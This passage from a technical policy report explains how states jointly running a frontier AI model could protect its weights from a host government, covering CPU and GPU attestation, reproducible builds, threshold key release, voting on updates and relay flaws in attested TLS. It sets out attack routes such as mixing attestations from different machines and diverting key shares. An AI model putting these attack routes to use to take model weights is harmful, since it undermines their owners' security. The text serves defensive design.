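The virtual machine has its own attestation. With Intel's TDX, the host builds the virtual machine by loading its initial contents into memory page by page. A piece of Intel software called the TDX module keeps a running hash of those pages (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026, *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration*). The module runs in a protected mode of the CPU that the hypervisor cannot enter. When the host finishes loading the pages, the module fixes the final hash, called the measurement, and allows the virtual machine to run. The host can load any software, but different software produces a different measurement.

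The virtual machine can then request a report from the module that covers both the virtual machine and the platform. A separate enclave on the same server signs this report and turns it into a "quote", which a remote verifier can check with Intel's certificates. The quote also includes security version numbers for the TDX module and other parts of the platform, and Intel raises these numbers when it fixes a serious flaw. AMD's system is similar. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a report signed with a key rooted in the chip, and an optional feature that lets the owner of a virtual machine commit to the expected measurement before launch.

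A genuine quote and a genuine GPU report are not enough if they come from different servers. A host could send the members a quote from an approved virtual machine in one rack and a report from a properly configured GPU in another, while the machine receiving the weights used a different GPU with its protection switched off. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, 2025) calls combining valid attestations from different machines a mix-and-match proxy attack.

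The usual remedy uses a field in the CPU's report that the virtual machine can fill with any data. In *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the virtual machine gets the GPU's report and includes it in this field of the TDX quote, so that one signature covers both. A key service releases the key that decrypts the machine's disk only after the measurements match. *C8s* (2026), a design for running large groups of confidential servers, also puts the GPU's evidence into a combined report for each machine.

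The CPU signs the contents of this field without checking them, so the link depends on the software in the virtual machine. That software has to request a fresh report from the same GPU it shares session keys with, and stop if the report is wrong. A modified program could insert a report from another GPU, but this would change the virtual machine's own measurement, and the members' verifiers would reject it. The members therefore need to approve the code that checks the GPU as carefully as the code that runs the model. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about AI models, also has the virtual machine treat the GPU as untrusted until it has checked the GPU's attestation. It excludes attacks that physically swap GPUs, although a host state would have ample opportunity to try this.

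### What researchers found inside an H100

Nvidia publishes only an outline of how this works. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed the rest from patents, conference talks, forum posts and their own experiments, and presented their results at MLSys 2026. Their server had AMD processors and eight H100s, but the setup supported only one GPU per confidential virtual machine, so the results do not cover the links between GPUs. They added logging code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, inserted modified libraries beneath the closed-source ones, and read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would.

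One experiment tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, the small storage locations that software uses to read and change a device's settings. The host reaches these registers through a 16 MB address range, which a program scanned four bytes at a time, making about 4.2 million reads. With the protection off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000) returned a nonzero value. With the protection on, only 1,042 did, while 99.78% returned zero and the rest returned errors.

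The firewall blocks nearly all of the information that the host could otherwise read. The remaining 1,042 fields are harder to judge because Nvidia does not document what most of its registers do. Some must stay visible so that operators can manage the hardware. Gu and colleagues asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed registers do and why they are necessary. The scan only read the registers, so it does not show which of them a host could change.

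The researchers then traced six kinds of traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU:

| Traffic | What the GPU enclave protects | What remains exposed to the host |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU system processor | The contents of commands and replies | Queue positions, message counts and other metadata, some of which the host can change |
| Small memory transfers through that processor | The data | Timing that hints at the size of a transfer |
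| Reports of memory errors | The contents | A pointer that moves when a new error occurs |
| Automatic movement of memory between CPU and GPU | The data and most of the commands | Queue pointers and completion signals used in setting up the channel |
| Commands to wipe memory | Integrity, through signatures | The commands themselves, and completion signals that the host can change |
| Programs and bulk data, including model weights | Unknown | Unknown |

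The command channel uses a table that lists where each message is in shared memory, and the table's first entry is its own address. An attacker can therefore find the table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address, then use it to locate the queues and watch which entries are active. A host might also make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands by changing the unencrypted queue positions, although it cannot forge the commands' contents.

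None of these leaks exposed any weights, and Gu and colleagues do not describe a working theft that uses them. For a company that rents a server, the leaks are mostly a privacy concern, because the operator could infer something about the work in progress. A host state that wanted the weights could study the same signals for years, looking for a way to interfere with the GPU. The researchers recommended that Nvidia also encrypt the metadata and make the timing of transfers more uniform.

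The last row of the table matters most for joint control, because model weights travel by that route. It runs through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming GPUs, whose main components are closed source. The researchers could see CUDA collect the right kinds of encryption keys, but not what it did with them, and they describe their account of this traffic as reasoned speculation. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) recorded decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB while 8.25 GiB of data moved from a Blackwell GPU to the CPU. This indirectly suggests that essentially all of the data crossed the connection encrypted. But weights travel in the opposite direction when a model loads, and the study measured speed and assumed the system was secure.

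Gu and colleagues could not inspect the firmware inside the GPU either, and even basic facts about it remain uncertain. For example, Nvidia attributes attestation to the foundation security processor in a talk but to SEC2 in its patents. The researchers consider this difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. Still, a member state would have to take Nvidia's word for how the GPU protects its keys or negotiate access to the firmware to check.

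The researchers sent all their findings to Nvidia's security response team, and their paper does not report a reply. It notes that earlier drivers signed the commands for wiping memory with a key they also used for other purposes, while the latest drivers have two dedicated keys, one for signing and one for encryption. The latest drivers do not yet use the encryption key, so the host can still read those commands.

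### Protecting the links between GPUs

A frontier model is too large for a single GPU. The one-terabyte model from the earlier example would need at least 13 80-GB H100s just to hold its weights. GPUs in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, and through switches that join several links. A host with physical access could try to tap these connections too.

Nvidia initially required GPUs to encrypt everything they sent over NVLink, using the same copy engines that handle traffic to the CPU. This could slow some workloads considerably. Nvidia later introduced a mode called Protected PCIe for the H100 and H200. It assigns eight GPUs and four switches to one confidential virtual machine and attests the switches as well as the GPUs. The mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to gain speed, which, according to Nvidia's documentation, changes the security model to trust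 those links.

In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, someone asked whether a physical attacker could read this traffic. The answer was yes, but the attacker would need an analyser for a proprietary connection, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice. Those obstacles might stop a dishonest technician, but a government that wanted a frontier model could afford the equipment and practise on spare servers.

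A tap on NVLink might not yield the weights. When a model answers queries, each GPU usually loads its own part of the weights through the encrypted connection to the CPU, and the links between GPUs carry mostly intermediate results. But some software copies weights from one GPU to another, and training sends updates to the weights across the links. On Hopper hardware, the member states would have to prohibit software that does either. Traffic between servers would still need its own encryption, because the one-terabyte model would not fit in the 640 GB of GPU memory in a server with eight H100s.

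Blackwell solves much of this problem with dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists support for up to eight GPUs in its B200 and B300 servers. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that the encryption works on eight-GPU B200 systems. Asad and Grunseid ran both inference and training on such a system. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, enough to hold the example model's weights with some room left.

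Yin and Wang found a remaining gap on the B300. They ran two confidential virtual machines on the same server, each with two GPUs, and each could see only its own pair. But the Fabric Manager, which configures the switches, runs on the host's side. A virtual machine can check the attestation of its GPUs and whether the links are working, but it cannot verify which version of the Fabric Manager configured them or where the switches are set to send its traffic. Encryption should limit the damage, because misrouted traffic would be unreadable without the keys. The host could still disrupt the links or study the pattern of traffic, and the members would have no signed evidence of how it had configured the switches.

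The bounce buffers may also disappear. A newer set of standards lets the CPU authenticate the GPU and then give it direct access to the virtual machine's private memory, while the PCIe hardware encrypts the connection. This would remove some of the complicated software in which Gu and colleagues found leaks. Adoption has been slow. They note that Nvidia's driver version 590 still supported only bounce buffers on Hopper and Blackwell, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method in February 2026. With the new method, an attacker who has physical access to the encrypted PCIe link might get the receiver to accept stale or corrupted data, according to a warning from CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws. Manufacturers can fix this with updated firmware.

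Nvidia's newest platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends protection from a server to a whole rack. The rack contains 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that it encrypts every connection among them. Nvidia says the platform's chips are in full production. The members could run very large models on one rack without sending data between separately protected servers. However, the verifier would have to check dozens of chips as one system, and it is unclear from the findings on the H100 whether Nvidia has closed the older gaps in the new design.

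### What a valid attestation leaves open

An attestation identifies a chip and the software loaded on it, but not the building where the chip is. Rezabek proposes to add this information by linking the CPU's quote to a Trusted Platform Module, a separate security chip that identifies the server. A prototype on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX showed that the link is practical. However, the proposal assumes that nobody in the data centre will tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable for a customer who trusts Google's data centres, but much less so for states that fear tampering by the host country's government. The link could still help those states if their inspectors recorded each server's identity at installation, since they could then refuse to release key shares to uninspected servers.

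A valid report also does not show who has physical access to the machine. A server in a sealed room and one with its case open on a laboratory bench can produce the same measurements. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that Nvidia's design should resist basic physical attacks, such as taps on PCIe or on the CPU's memory connections, but they exclude sophisticated ones. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes all physical attacks from the protection, along with side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use). A host that extracted a signing key from a chip could forge the report.

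The measurements also identify the approved code but do not show that it is safe. In a joint review by Google and Intel, Swidowski and colleagues found five vulnerabilities in the TDX module, one of which allowed a malicious host to take over a confidential virtual machine completely. Intel has since fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers. But they were present in the latest production version in 2025, so a server could have passed every check while its host was able to read the protected memory. Verifiers can now use the security version numbers to reject the flawed release, but they could not do so before anyone had discovered the flaws. Intel gave the reviewers the source code of the TDX module, whereas Gu and colleagues did not have the source code of Nvidia's firmware. Intel did not give the reviewers the source code of MCHECK, a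 complex component that checks the CPU's configuration.

The software that the members write or choose can also have flaws. Nvidia says its design does not protect against vulnerable inference code or a malicious virtual machine image. If the approved program has a bug that lets a user's query read arbitrary memory, the hardware will still attest the program, and the host can then obtain the weights by sending queries.

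An attestation describes the software as it was when measured. Nvidia says the check typically happens once, at start-up. The members can request it again with a new nonce, and *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* describes a system in which a network of validators keeps checking machines while they run. Repeated checks can catch a server that has restarted with different software. They are much less useful against an attacker who takes over the approved program while it is running, because changes to the contents of memory do not alter the launch measurement.

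## Agreeing on the configuration that may receive the key

Before the members accept a hash as a reference value, they have to settle whether the software behind it keeps the weights secret.

Suppose the members are considering two programs. Both decrypt the weights inside the enclave and load them onto the GPUs. The first can then only take a question, run the model and return the answer. The second also has an export command, which an engineer added so that operators could back up the model. If the members approve the second program, the host can use that command to obtain a readable copy of the weights, even though the hardware would work as designed and the attestation would pass.

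Ordinary AI software has many functions that copy weights, because its users normally own them. It saves checkpoints (copies of the weights at some stage of training), writes memory to disk after a crash, and lets engineers log in remotely. Reviewers are probably more likely to approve these functions than one labelled "export". Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) requires the enclave program, which has to decrypt the weights, to do nothing with them beyond what is strictly necessary to run the model.

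### What the members have to fix

| Item | What the members decide | What the host could do if they left it open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Which CPU and GPU models, and which individual devices, may take part | Choose an older model with weaker protection |
| Firmware | The lowest acceptable version of each component | Run a version with a known flaw |
| Debug mode | Off on every processor | Inspect the enclave's memory |
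| Operating system | The exact image, without unnecessary components | Attack software that the model does not need |
| Model code | The exact inference or training program | Use a version that exports weights |
| Outputs | The type and maximum amount of data that may leave | Carry the weights out in pieces |
| Network | Which services the enclave may contact | Connect it to a server that collects data |
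| Logging | What the program may record outside the enclave | Read queries, answers or fragments of memory |
| New checkpoints | Which key encrypts them before they leave | Receive the newly trained weights in readable form |

These rules bind the host only if they are part of the measured software. A firewall on the host's computers does not restrict the host, because the host can change the firewall's settings without affecting the enclave's measurement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can decrypt the weights in debug mode, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the enclave as well.

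A limit on outputs can slow theft even when other safeguards fail. At one gigabyte a day, the one-terabyte model from the earlier example would take 1,000 days to copy. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut this to 500 days. A heavily used model would need a higher limit to leave room for legitimate answers, so the limit would protect it less.

Training is harder to restrict than inference because the program has to write new weights to the host's disks. The approved code must encrypt every checkpoint before it leaves the enclave. With threshold decryption, the code can generate a new key for each checkpoint and wrap it with the members' public key. That public key must be part of the measured configuration. Otherwise, the host could substitute its own public key in a settings file and decrypt every checkpoint. Members who rebuild a single model key could reuse it for checkpoints,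 but Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that encrypting too much data under one key can exceed a cipher's safe limits.

### Who keeps the list

Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* divides these responsibilities among several parties in a commercial deployment. The model's owner defines the approved measurements and the conditions for releasing the key. A key-release authority owns the reference values and the verifier's policy. The platform operator manages the servers and their firmware. The other parties rely on the operator to keep the service available but do not trust it with the weights or the key.

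In the joint design, the member states together act as the model's owner, the host state is the platform operator, and each member is the key-release authority for its own share. Having several authorities removes a weakness of the commercial version, which does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the release policy can in effect decrypt the model. If nine members keep separate lists of approved configurations and the threshold is six, an attacker has to alter six lists. This advantage disappears if every release service automatically copies its list from one shared server.

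### How rival states can agree on a hash

Nvidia expects commercial partners to agree on signed files and measured builds without having unrestricted access to each other's source code. It says high-assurance deployments may need source review, an outside audit or evidence from reproducible builds. A project among states that fear theft by one another is a high-assurance deployment.

The members can share the enclave program's source code freely because it contains no secrets, and the weights and keys arrive only after the program starts. But computers run a compiled file, and a member that compiled the program for everyone could add an export function that does not appear in the source.

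A reproducible build turns the same source code into the same file every time. Each member compiles the program on its own computers and compares the file's hash with the other members' hashes. If they all match, no member has secretly changed the file during compilation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that building the program often takes three steps: compiling it, combining it with the other software it needs, and packaging the result for the enclave. All three steps have to be reproducible.

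Getting the same hash from separate builds is difficult for large systems. *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems* (Shi, Wen and colleagues, 2021) attributes mismatches to the build environment, the tools and the software itself. For example, a tool that writes the current time into its output produces a different hash on every run. Hashes can also match when every member's build has the same fault. If the members all use the same tampered compiler, they will all produce the same tampered program.

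The United Kingdom has checked source code from a supplier it did not fully trust. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examine its products. A board chaired by the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre oversees the work. The reviewers needed to know that the source code they read matched the code running in British networks. Otherwise, as Tom's Hardware's *UK Report* explains, Huawei could have shown them a clean version and installed one with a backdoor.

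After nine years the centre had matched the source code to the product for only eight builds, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Each match still took a special project rather than resulting from Huawei's normal process. Four British operators were also using five versions of the same 5G base station, all of which the centre had to analyse. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) reported better progress. Huawei had met the matching requirement for eight builds during 2020 and had promised to meet it for all officially released carrier products sold in the UK from December 2020. Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei* says that the annual reports have not been published since 2021, so outsiders cannot use them to check whether Huawei kept its promise.

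A joint AI project should find this easier, because it can require reproducible builds from the start and use one version at every site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also expect that a well-designed enclave program could run many different models without frequent changes. Smaller members could still have trouble with staffing. The Banbury centre had 39 people at the end of 2019 to examine the products of one company. A member that relied on an ally's reviewers would save money, but the project would have one fewer independent check.

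Reviewers may also have reasons to keep their discoveries secret. In 2019 the British authorities delayed giving Huawei the full details of a nationally significant flaw so that they could protect British networks first. A host state would have a much stronger reason for silence, because it could use a flaw in the approved program to take the weights. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggests developing parts of such systems openly and paying large rewards to anyone who finds an important flaw. The rewards would give outsiders a reason to report flaws that a government might hide.

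When their builds match and their reviewers are satisfied, the members sign the hash and its version number. Each release service accepts only versions with enough valid signatures. It can also require the version to appear in a public append-only log. Each new state of the log depends on a hash of everything before it, so nobody can alter or shorten the log without detection. Web browsers already rely on such logs to expose falsely issued website certificates.

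A host that stole several members' signing keys could sign a program containing a command to export the model. To obtain the key shares, it would still have to publish the program's hash in the log, where other members could see that none of their builds produced it. They might notice too late, since the host needs only minutes to copy the model. A mandatory 48-hour wait between publication and first use would give them time to object. The members also need to compare their copies of the log, because its operator could otherwise show them different versions.

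### Where checking the code stops

The members cannot use reproducible builds for closed firmware, because they have no source code to compile. For a GPU's firmware, they can only compare its hash with the one Nvidia published.

Finished chips are harder to check than firmware. According to Harack and colleagues, no known method can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a clean sample does not show that the other chips are clean. Supervising production might solve this, but it could reveal trade secrets that manufacturers and their governments guard closely.

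Random testing works much better against large-scale cheating than against theft of a model. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider testing one device in a thousand. If an attacker has altered 1,000 devices, inspectors have a 63% chance of selecting at least one. But an attacker who wants the weights may need only one altered device, and inspectors would have a 0.1% chance of selecting it. To have an even chance of catching it by destructive testing, the members would have to destroy half their chips.

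Aarne and Petrie propose that two rival blocs each make a security processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the processors' outputs differed, so each bloc's chip would guard against a backdoor in the other's. They suggest that raising security from 5% to 10% of the system's cost would be tolerable. However, duplicating the security processor does not make the GPU trustworthy, and the GPU still handles readable weights.

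The members could instead limit what a compromised GPU can send out. Harack and colleagues describe gateways at the edge of a data centre that use keys from both sides to encrypt everything leaving it, so that neither side can read the output alone. The gateways could use simpler chips that inspectors can examine more reliably. This arrangement suits checkpoints, which no member should be able to read alone, better than answers, which users have to read. The gateways could also enforce the limit on outputs, so that it would still hold if someone took over the model program. Harack and colleagues warn that an operator might still hide information in apparently random details of permitted outputs, such as the last digits of numbers.

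They think both sides could verify the hardware and code with existing technology, but only after significant work to rebuild systems so that both can check them. Inspectors would work intensively at the start, then return for random checks, at a member's request, or when the host changed the hardware. AI chips fail often, so inspectors would regularly have to deal with replacements, and the list of approved devices would change frequently. The cost of having an inspector present for every repair is still unknown.

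### An urgent security update

Suppose a researcher privately reports on Monday a flaw in the approved operating system that lets the host read the enclave's memory. A patch is ready on Tuesday. The members have to review it, build the new image, compare their hashes and sign the result. If they also require the new version to be in the public log for 48 hours, it cannot receive the key before Thursday.

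If every member must consent to a security fix, one slow or hostile government can delay it indefinitely. The host may have the strongest motive to do so, because the vulnerable machines are in its territory. Its experts could compare the old and new code to find the flaw, and the host could then withhold consent while it uses the flaw to take the weights.

The members could avoid the delay by letting a small security team approve urgent updates. But that team could approve any program, including one with an export command. The key would still be split among nine states, yet the team would decide what software could receive it. A host could try to bribe, threaten or infiltrate the team instead of persuading six governments.

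An urgent patch can also create new problems. In 2019 the Banbury centre found critical vulnerabilities in some of Huawei's broadband equipment. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that Huawei fixed them but introduced another major issue in the process. The board's 2021 report says that Huawei later rewrote some of the affected code and fixed all these vulnerabilities.

The members can avoid much of the dilemma by withdrawing the old version before they approve a new one. On Monday their release services stop sending shares to the flawed version. Machines that already hold the key may keep running until their permission expires, so the members should confirm that these machines have shut down before showing the patch to the host. They can then review the patch without leaving the flaw open. The model is unavailable until they approve the patch, but this is better than letting the host copy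 the model, because they could not recover the copy.

The old version must be withdrawn from the list even if the patch arrives immediately, because the host could otherwise restart that version and request the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack. A verifier can block it by rejecting old version numbers, as long as the hardware reports those numbers correctly.

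### Voting on approval, withdrawal and rollback

The key threshold limits what any voting rule in the treaty can achieve. With a threshold of six out of nine members, any six can reprogram their release services to accept a version that the other three oppose, and any four can block a version.

The table compares four approval rules, assuming everyone follows them. Each member has an 80% chance of completing its review within three days, independently of the others.

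| Approval rule | Chance of approval within three days | Who can block a patch | Who can approve a harmful version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine members | 13% | Any member | All nine together |
| Six of nine | 91% | Any four members | Any six members |
| US and five of the other eight | 75% | US alone, or any four others | US and any five others |
| Delegated security team | Depends on the team | The team | The team |

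Six of nine seems the best of these rules for approving software, because it is reasonably fast and matches the key threshold. Under Forethought's plan, an American veto would let the largest host, the United States, block the repair of a flaw that it was exploiting. Four other members could withdraw the vulnerable version, but they could not approve its replacement without American consent.

Withdrawing a version should require fewer votes than approving one, because delay is dangerous and stopping the model exposes no weights. The members could let any one of them suspend a version for a week and require three others to agree to an extension. This would give a member that discovers a flaw time to convince the others. A limit on repeated suspensions would prevent one member from keeping the model switched off.

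The members can also choose different rules for different kinds of change. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes this option in its design for updating rules on AI chips. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could even change the rules for accepting future updates. Such an update should require a higher threshold than a routine patch, because a temporary majority could otherwise use it to weaken every later vote.

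Operators may want to roll back an update that makes the model slow or unreliable. If the members withdrew the previous version for security reasons, restoring it should require a full new approval. If the previous version has no known flaw, the members can keep both versions on the list for a short time so that a rollback doesn't need another vote. The device may still block a firmware rollback. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection that makes a device reject firmware below a stored version number, so the supplier may have to reissue the older code under a higher number.

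Aarne and Petrie also list time limits on updates and a baseline set of rules as a fallback. For the model key, every approval would expire unless six members renewed it, so an outdated version could not stay in use just because nobody had organised a vote to withdraw it. The fallback could be a minimal program that answers queries but cannot train the model or save new weights. It would keep a basic service running while the members argued about a larger update, but they would still have to withdraw the fallback if they found a flaw in it.

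## Releasing the key, and the control that remains afterwards

Once the members have approved a configuration, a machine running it can request the model key. The machine is in the host state, and the host carries every message between it and the other members. The release protocol must therefore stay secure even if the host reads, delays, alters or replays those messages.

### The release, step by step

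The host starts the approved software in a confidential virtual machine and gives it access to the encrypted weights. With nine members and a threshold of six, the release then goes as follows.

1. The enclave generates a new key pair for this request. The public key can only encrypt, so anyone may see it. The private key stays in protected memory.
2. The enclave contacts the nine release services, and each replies with a random challenge.
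3. The enclave collects reports from its GPUs and hashes them together with the nine challenges, the public key and the name of the encrypted file. It puts this hash in the free field of the CPU's attestation, which the hardware signs.
4. The enclave sends the attestation and the hashed items to every member. Each member's own verifier recomputes the hash, looks for its own challenge, and compares the measurements and device identities with its own lists.
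5. The national authority approves or refuses the request.
6. Each approving member encrypts its share to the enclave's public key, adds the hash from step 3 so that the share can answer only this request, and signs the message.
7. The enclave checks the signatures, decrypts six shares and rebuilds the model key.
8. The enclave decrypts the weights, checks that they are the approved file, and erases the shares, the private key and the model key. Then it starts the model.

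The enclave hashes the items in step 3 because the free field holds only 64 bytes on Intel's and AMD's processors, and nine 32-byte challenges alone would take 288 bytes. If the members use threshold decryption, they send partial results instead of shares in step 6.

| Omitted check | What the host could do |
|---|---|
| The attestation covers the public key | Substitute its own public key and read every share |
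| The attestation covers new challenges | Reuse an old attestation from an enclave whose private key it has since extracted |
| The measurements match the member's list | Run a version that exports the weights |
| The attestation covers the GPUs | Send the weights to a GPU with its protection switched off |
| The device is on the approved list | Run the approved software on a machine in its own laboratory |
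| The shares carry the members' signatures | Supply six false shares, so that the enclave rebuilds a key the host chose |
| The weights match the approved file | Use that false key to load a different model under the project's name |
| The enclave erases the keys | Extract the model key long after loading and decrypt every file it opens |

Leaving the public key out of the attestation would be the worst of these mistakes, because the host could then substitute another key by changing a few bytes in a message, without attacking any hardware. This would work even if the enclave were genuine and its software correct.

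Erasing the keys matters because they are much smaller than the weights. A side channel that leaks one byte per second would reveal a 32-byte key in 32 seconds but would take about 32,000 years to reveal a one-terabyte model. Erasure reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the key has to stay in memory while the file is decrypted, which takes 200 seconds at five gigabytes per second.

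The enclave also needs a deadline for collecting shares. Suppose five members approve and the other four refuse. If the enclave kept the five shares, the host could leave the machine running for months until one more member gave in, even if some of the first five had since changed their minds. The enclave should therefore erase an incomplete set after, say, an hour.

### From one broker to nine

Companies already sell products that carry out most of this sequence, with a single broker deciding whether to release the key. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a reference design based on Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running ordinary cloud software inside confidential virtual machines. An agent in the virtual machine sends the hardware's evidence to a Key Broker Service. The broker forwards it to an attestation service, which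 compares it with reference values and can delegate part of the checking to online services run by Nvidia or Intel. If the evidence passes, the broker issues a token, which the agent uses to request a particular key. The broker then fetches the key from its store and delivers it into the virtual machine.

Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a similar system for a company that licenses a model to a customer. The company gives the customer an encrypted copy and gives the key to a broker, which runs in a confidential virtual machine. A customer who changes the program or its start-up options still has the encrypted copy but does not get the key. One difficulty was that the attestation covered only the software present when a server started, not the programs started later. Two programs on the same server therefore had identical attestations,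 and either could have fetched the other's secrets until the company gave each program its own identity. The member states can avoid this problem by running only one program in each virtual machine and including that program in the launch measurement.

A joint project would have to drop the shared token, because whoever controlled the attestation service that issued it could collect all nine members' key shares. Each member should run its own verifier on its own computers. The member can download Nvidia's certificates and reference files, but it should do the comparison itself rather than rely on a yes or no from Nvidia's online service.

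The software in the enclave would change too, because the commercial agent is built to receive one complete key from one broker. The new agent has to contact nine release services, match their replies to the same request and combine the shares. This code handles the model key, so the members need to review it as part of the agreed configuration.

Separate lists can also leave the model without a usable version. Suppose four members have withdrawn the old version during an update and five have approved the new one. Only five members still accept the old version, so neither version can collect six shares. This is safe, but the model stays off until a sixth member reviews and approves the new version.

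### Connections that end at the wrong machine

Computers usually protect their connections with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites. Attested TLS adds an attestation, which is supposed to assure the client that the connection ends inside an enclave. In key release, the client is the member's release service.

*Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, July 2026) showed that a common form of attested TLS doesn't provide this assurance. This form sends the attestation during the handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up a connection. The two sides first agree on a shared secret and derive a handshake key from it to protect the remaining set-up messages. They derive the application key, which protects the actual data, only at the end. The attestation is sent before the application key exists, so it cannot refer to that key.

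The researchers used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, to test seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection. Depending on the method, the attestation included a random number from the client, a value computed from the client's opening message, the server's public key, or some combination of these. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, 2026) reports that only three of the seven methods bound the attestation to the shared secret. None bound it to the application key, and none prevented a relay attack. The researchers also propose a new method, which binds the attestation to the handshake key but not to the application key.

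In a relay attack on key release, the member's service connects to a server that the host controls. The server passes the member's challenge to a genuine enclave and forwards the enclave's attestation to the member. The attestation passes the member's checks, but the connection ends at the host's server. If the member then sends its share protected only by TLS, the host can read it. Once the host has read enough members' shares, it can reconstruct the model key.

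The difficulty of the attack depends on what the attestation contains. If it contains only the client's random number, the host just has to forward messages. Sardar and colleagues attribute this kind of attestation to Meta, and SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the affected system as Private Processing for WhatsApp. If the attestation also contains the server's public key, the attacker must first steal the matching private key. NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the entry for this flaw in the US government's vulnerability database, describes such a case in Cocos AI, a confidential computing system. The entry lists physical access to the server as one way to steal the key. Customers of a well-guarded cloud company may worry less about physical access, but a host state has it from the start.

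The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar notes that this is higher than the scores of several well-known attacks on the enclave hardware and concludes that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is less useful for member states because some of the physical attacks it includes have no score, and chip makers commonly exclude such attacks from the protection they promise.

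Developers have begun to abandon attestation during the handshake. In July 2026 an industry consortium archived its vulnerable demonstration code, and the proponents of a draft internet standard withdrew it. By September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues) listed eleven published advisories and database entries for this design, two of them rated 9.1. One supplier, Privasys, had by then moved to attestation after the handshake.

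The eight-step protocol above does not depend on attested TLS. Each member encrypts its share to a public key that the attestation covers, so a host that diverts the connection cannot read the share without extracting the private key from the enclave. In the vulnerable designs, by contrast, the attested key often only authenticates the server, so a thief who steals it can set up new connections with encryption keys of their choosing, as Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. They also distinguish keys that a server reuses for a long time from keys that exist for one session. A new key pair for each request limits a thief to the shares sent for that request. This limit helps a joint AI project less than usual, because one complete set of shares is enough to get the model.

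Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the flaw is in one way of combining attestation with TLS, not in the hardware or in attestation itself. Van Lare works for Anjuna, which sells a confidential computing product, but the analysis by Sardar and colleagues supports the point. Van Lare recommends attesting each enclave first, giving it a secret, and then using that secret to set up the connection. This works well for later traffic between enclaves, but it does not explain how the first secret reaches the right enclave. For that, the members still need the attested public key.

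### The right software on the wrong machine

Encrypting to an attested key does not stop every diversion. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes an attacker who silently redirects a connection from one genuine enclave to another that runs identical software on a different machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura) had earlier reported such attacks on two attested TLS protocols, one of them Intel's. A host could use the same method to send a key request from a laboratory machine on which it had installed probes. The machine's software, attestation and public key would all be valid.

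The verifier has to identify the machine requesting the key. Sakurai's solution uses the unique identifier that the manufacturer gives each CPU. The organisation that manages a machine signs a certificate for its identifier, and the verifier checks that the certified identifier matches the one in the attestation. The check added about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. It works even if the attacker has stolen the laboratory machine's attestation key, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to the laboratory machine's identifier, which the organisation has not certified. Intel offers a similar system for its processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies.

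Sakurai assumes that the attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, which is false if the organisation is the host state. The members' inspectors would have to sign the certificates instead. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai criticises as expensive, is a closer model. Its members witness machines in person and add them to a shared register by majority vote. Rival states would probably think this worth the cost. They would also need seals or cameras, because a listed machine keeps its identifier even if the host moves it to a laboratory.

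### Repairs to attested TLS

Members who want to send shares directly through TLS can attest after the handshake, when the application key exists. *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) specifies a way to do this, which Sardar expects to bind the attestation to the application key. It was still a draft in September 2026, according to the document list on *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)*, the page of the IETF internet standards group working on the problem.

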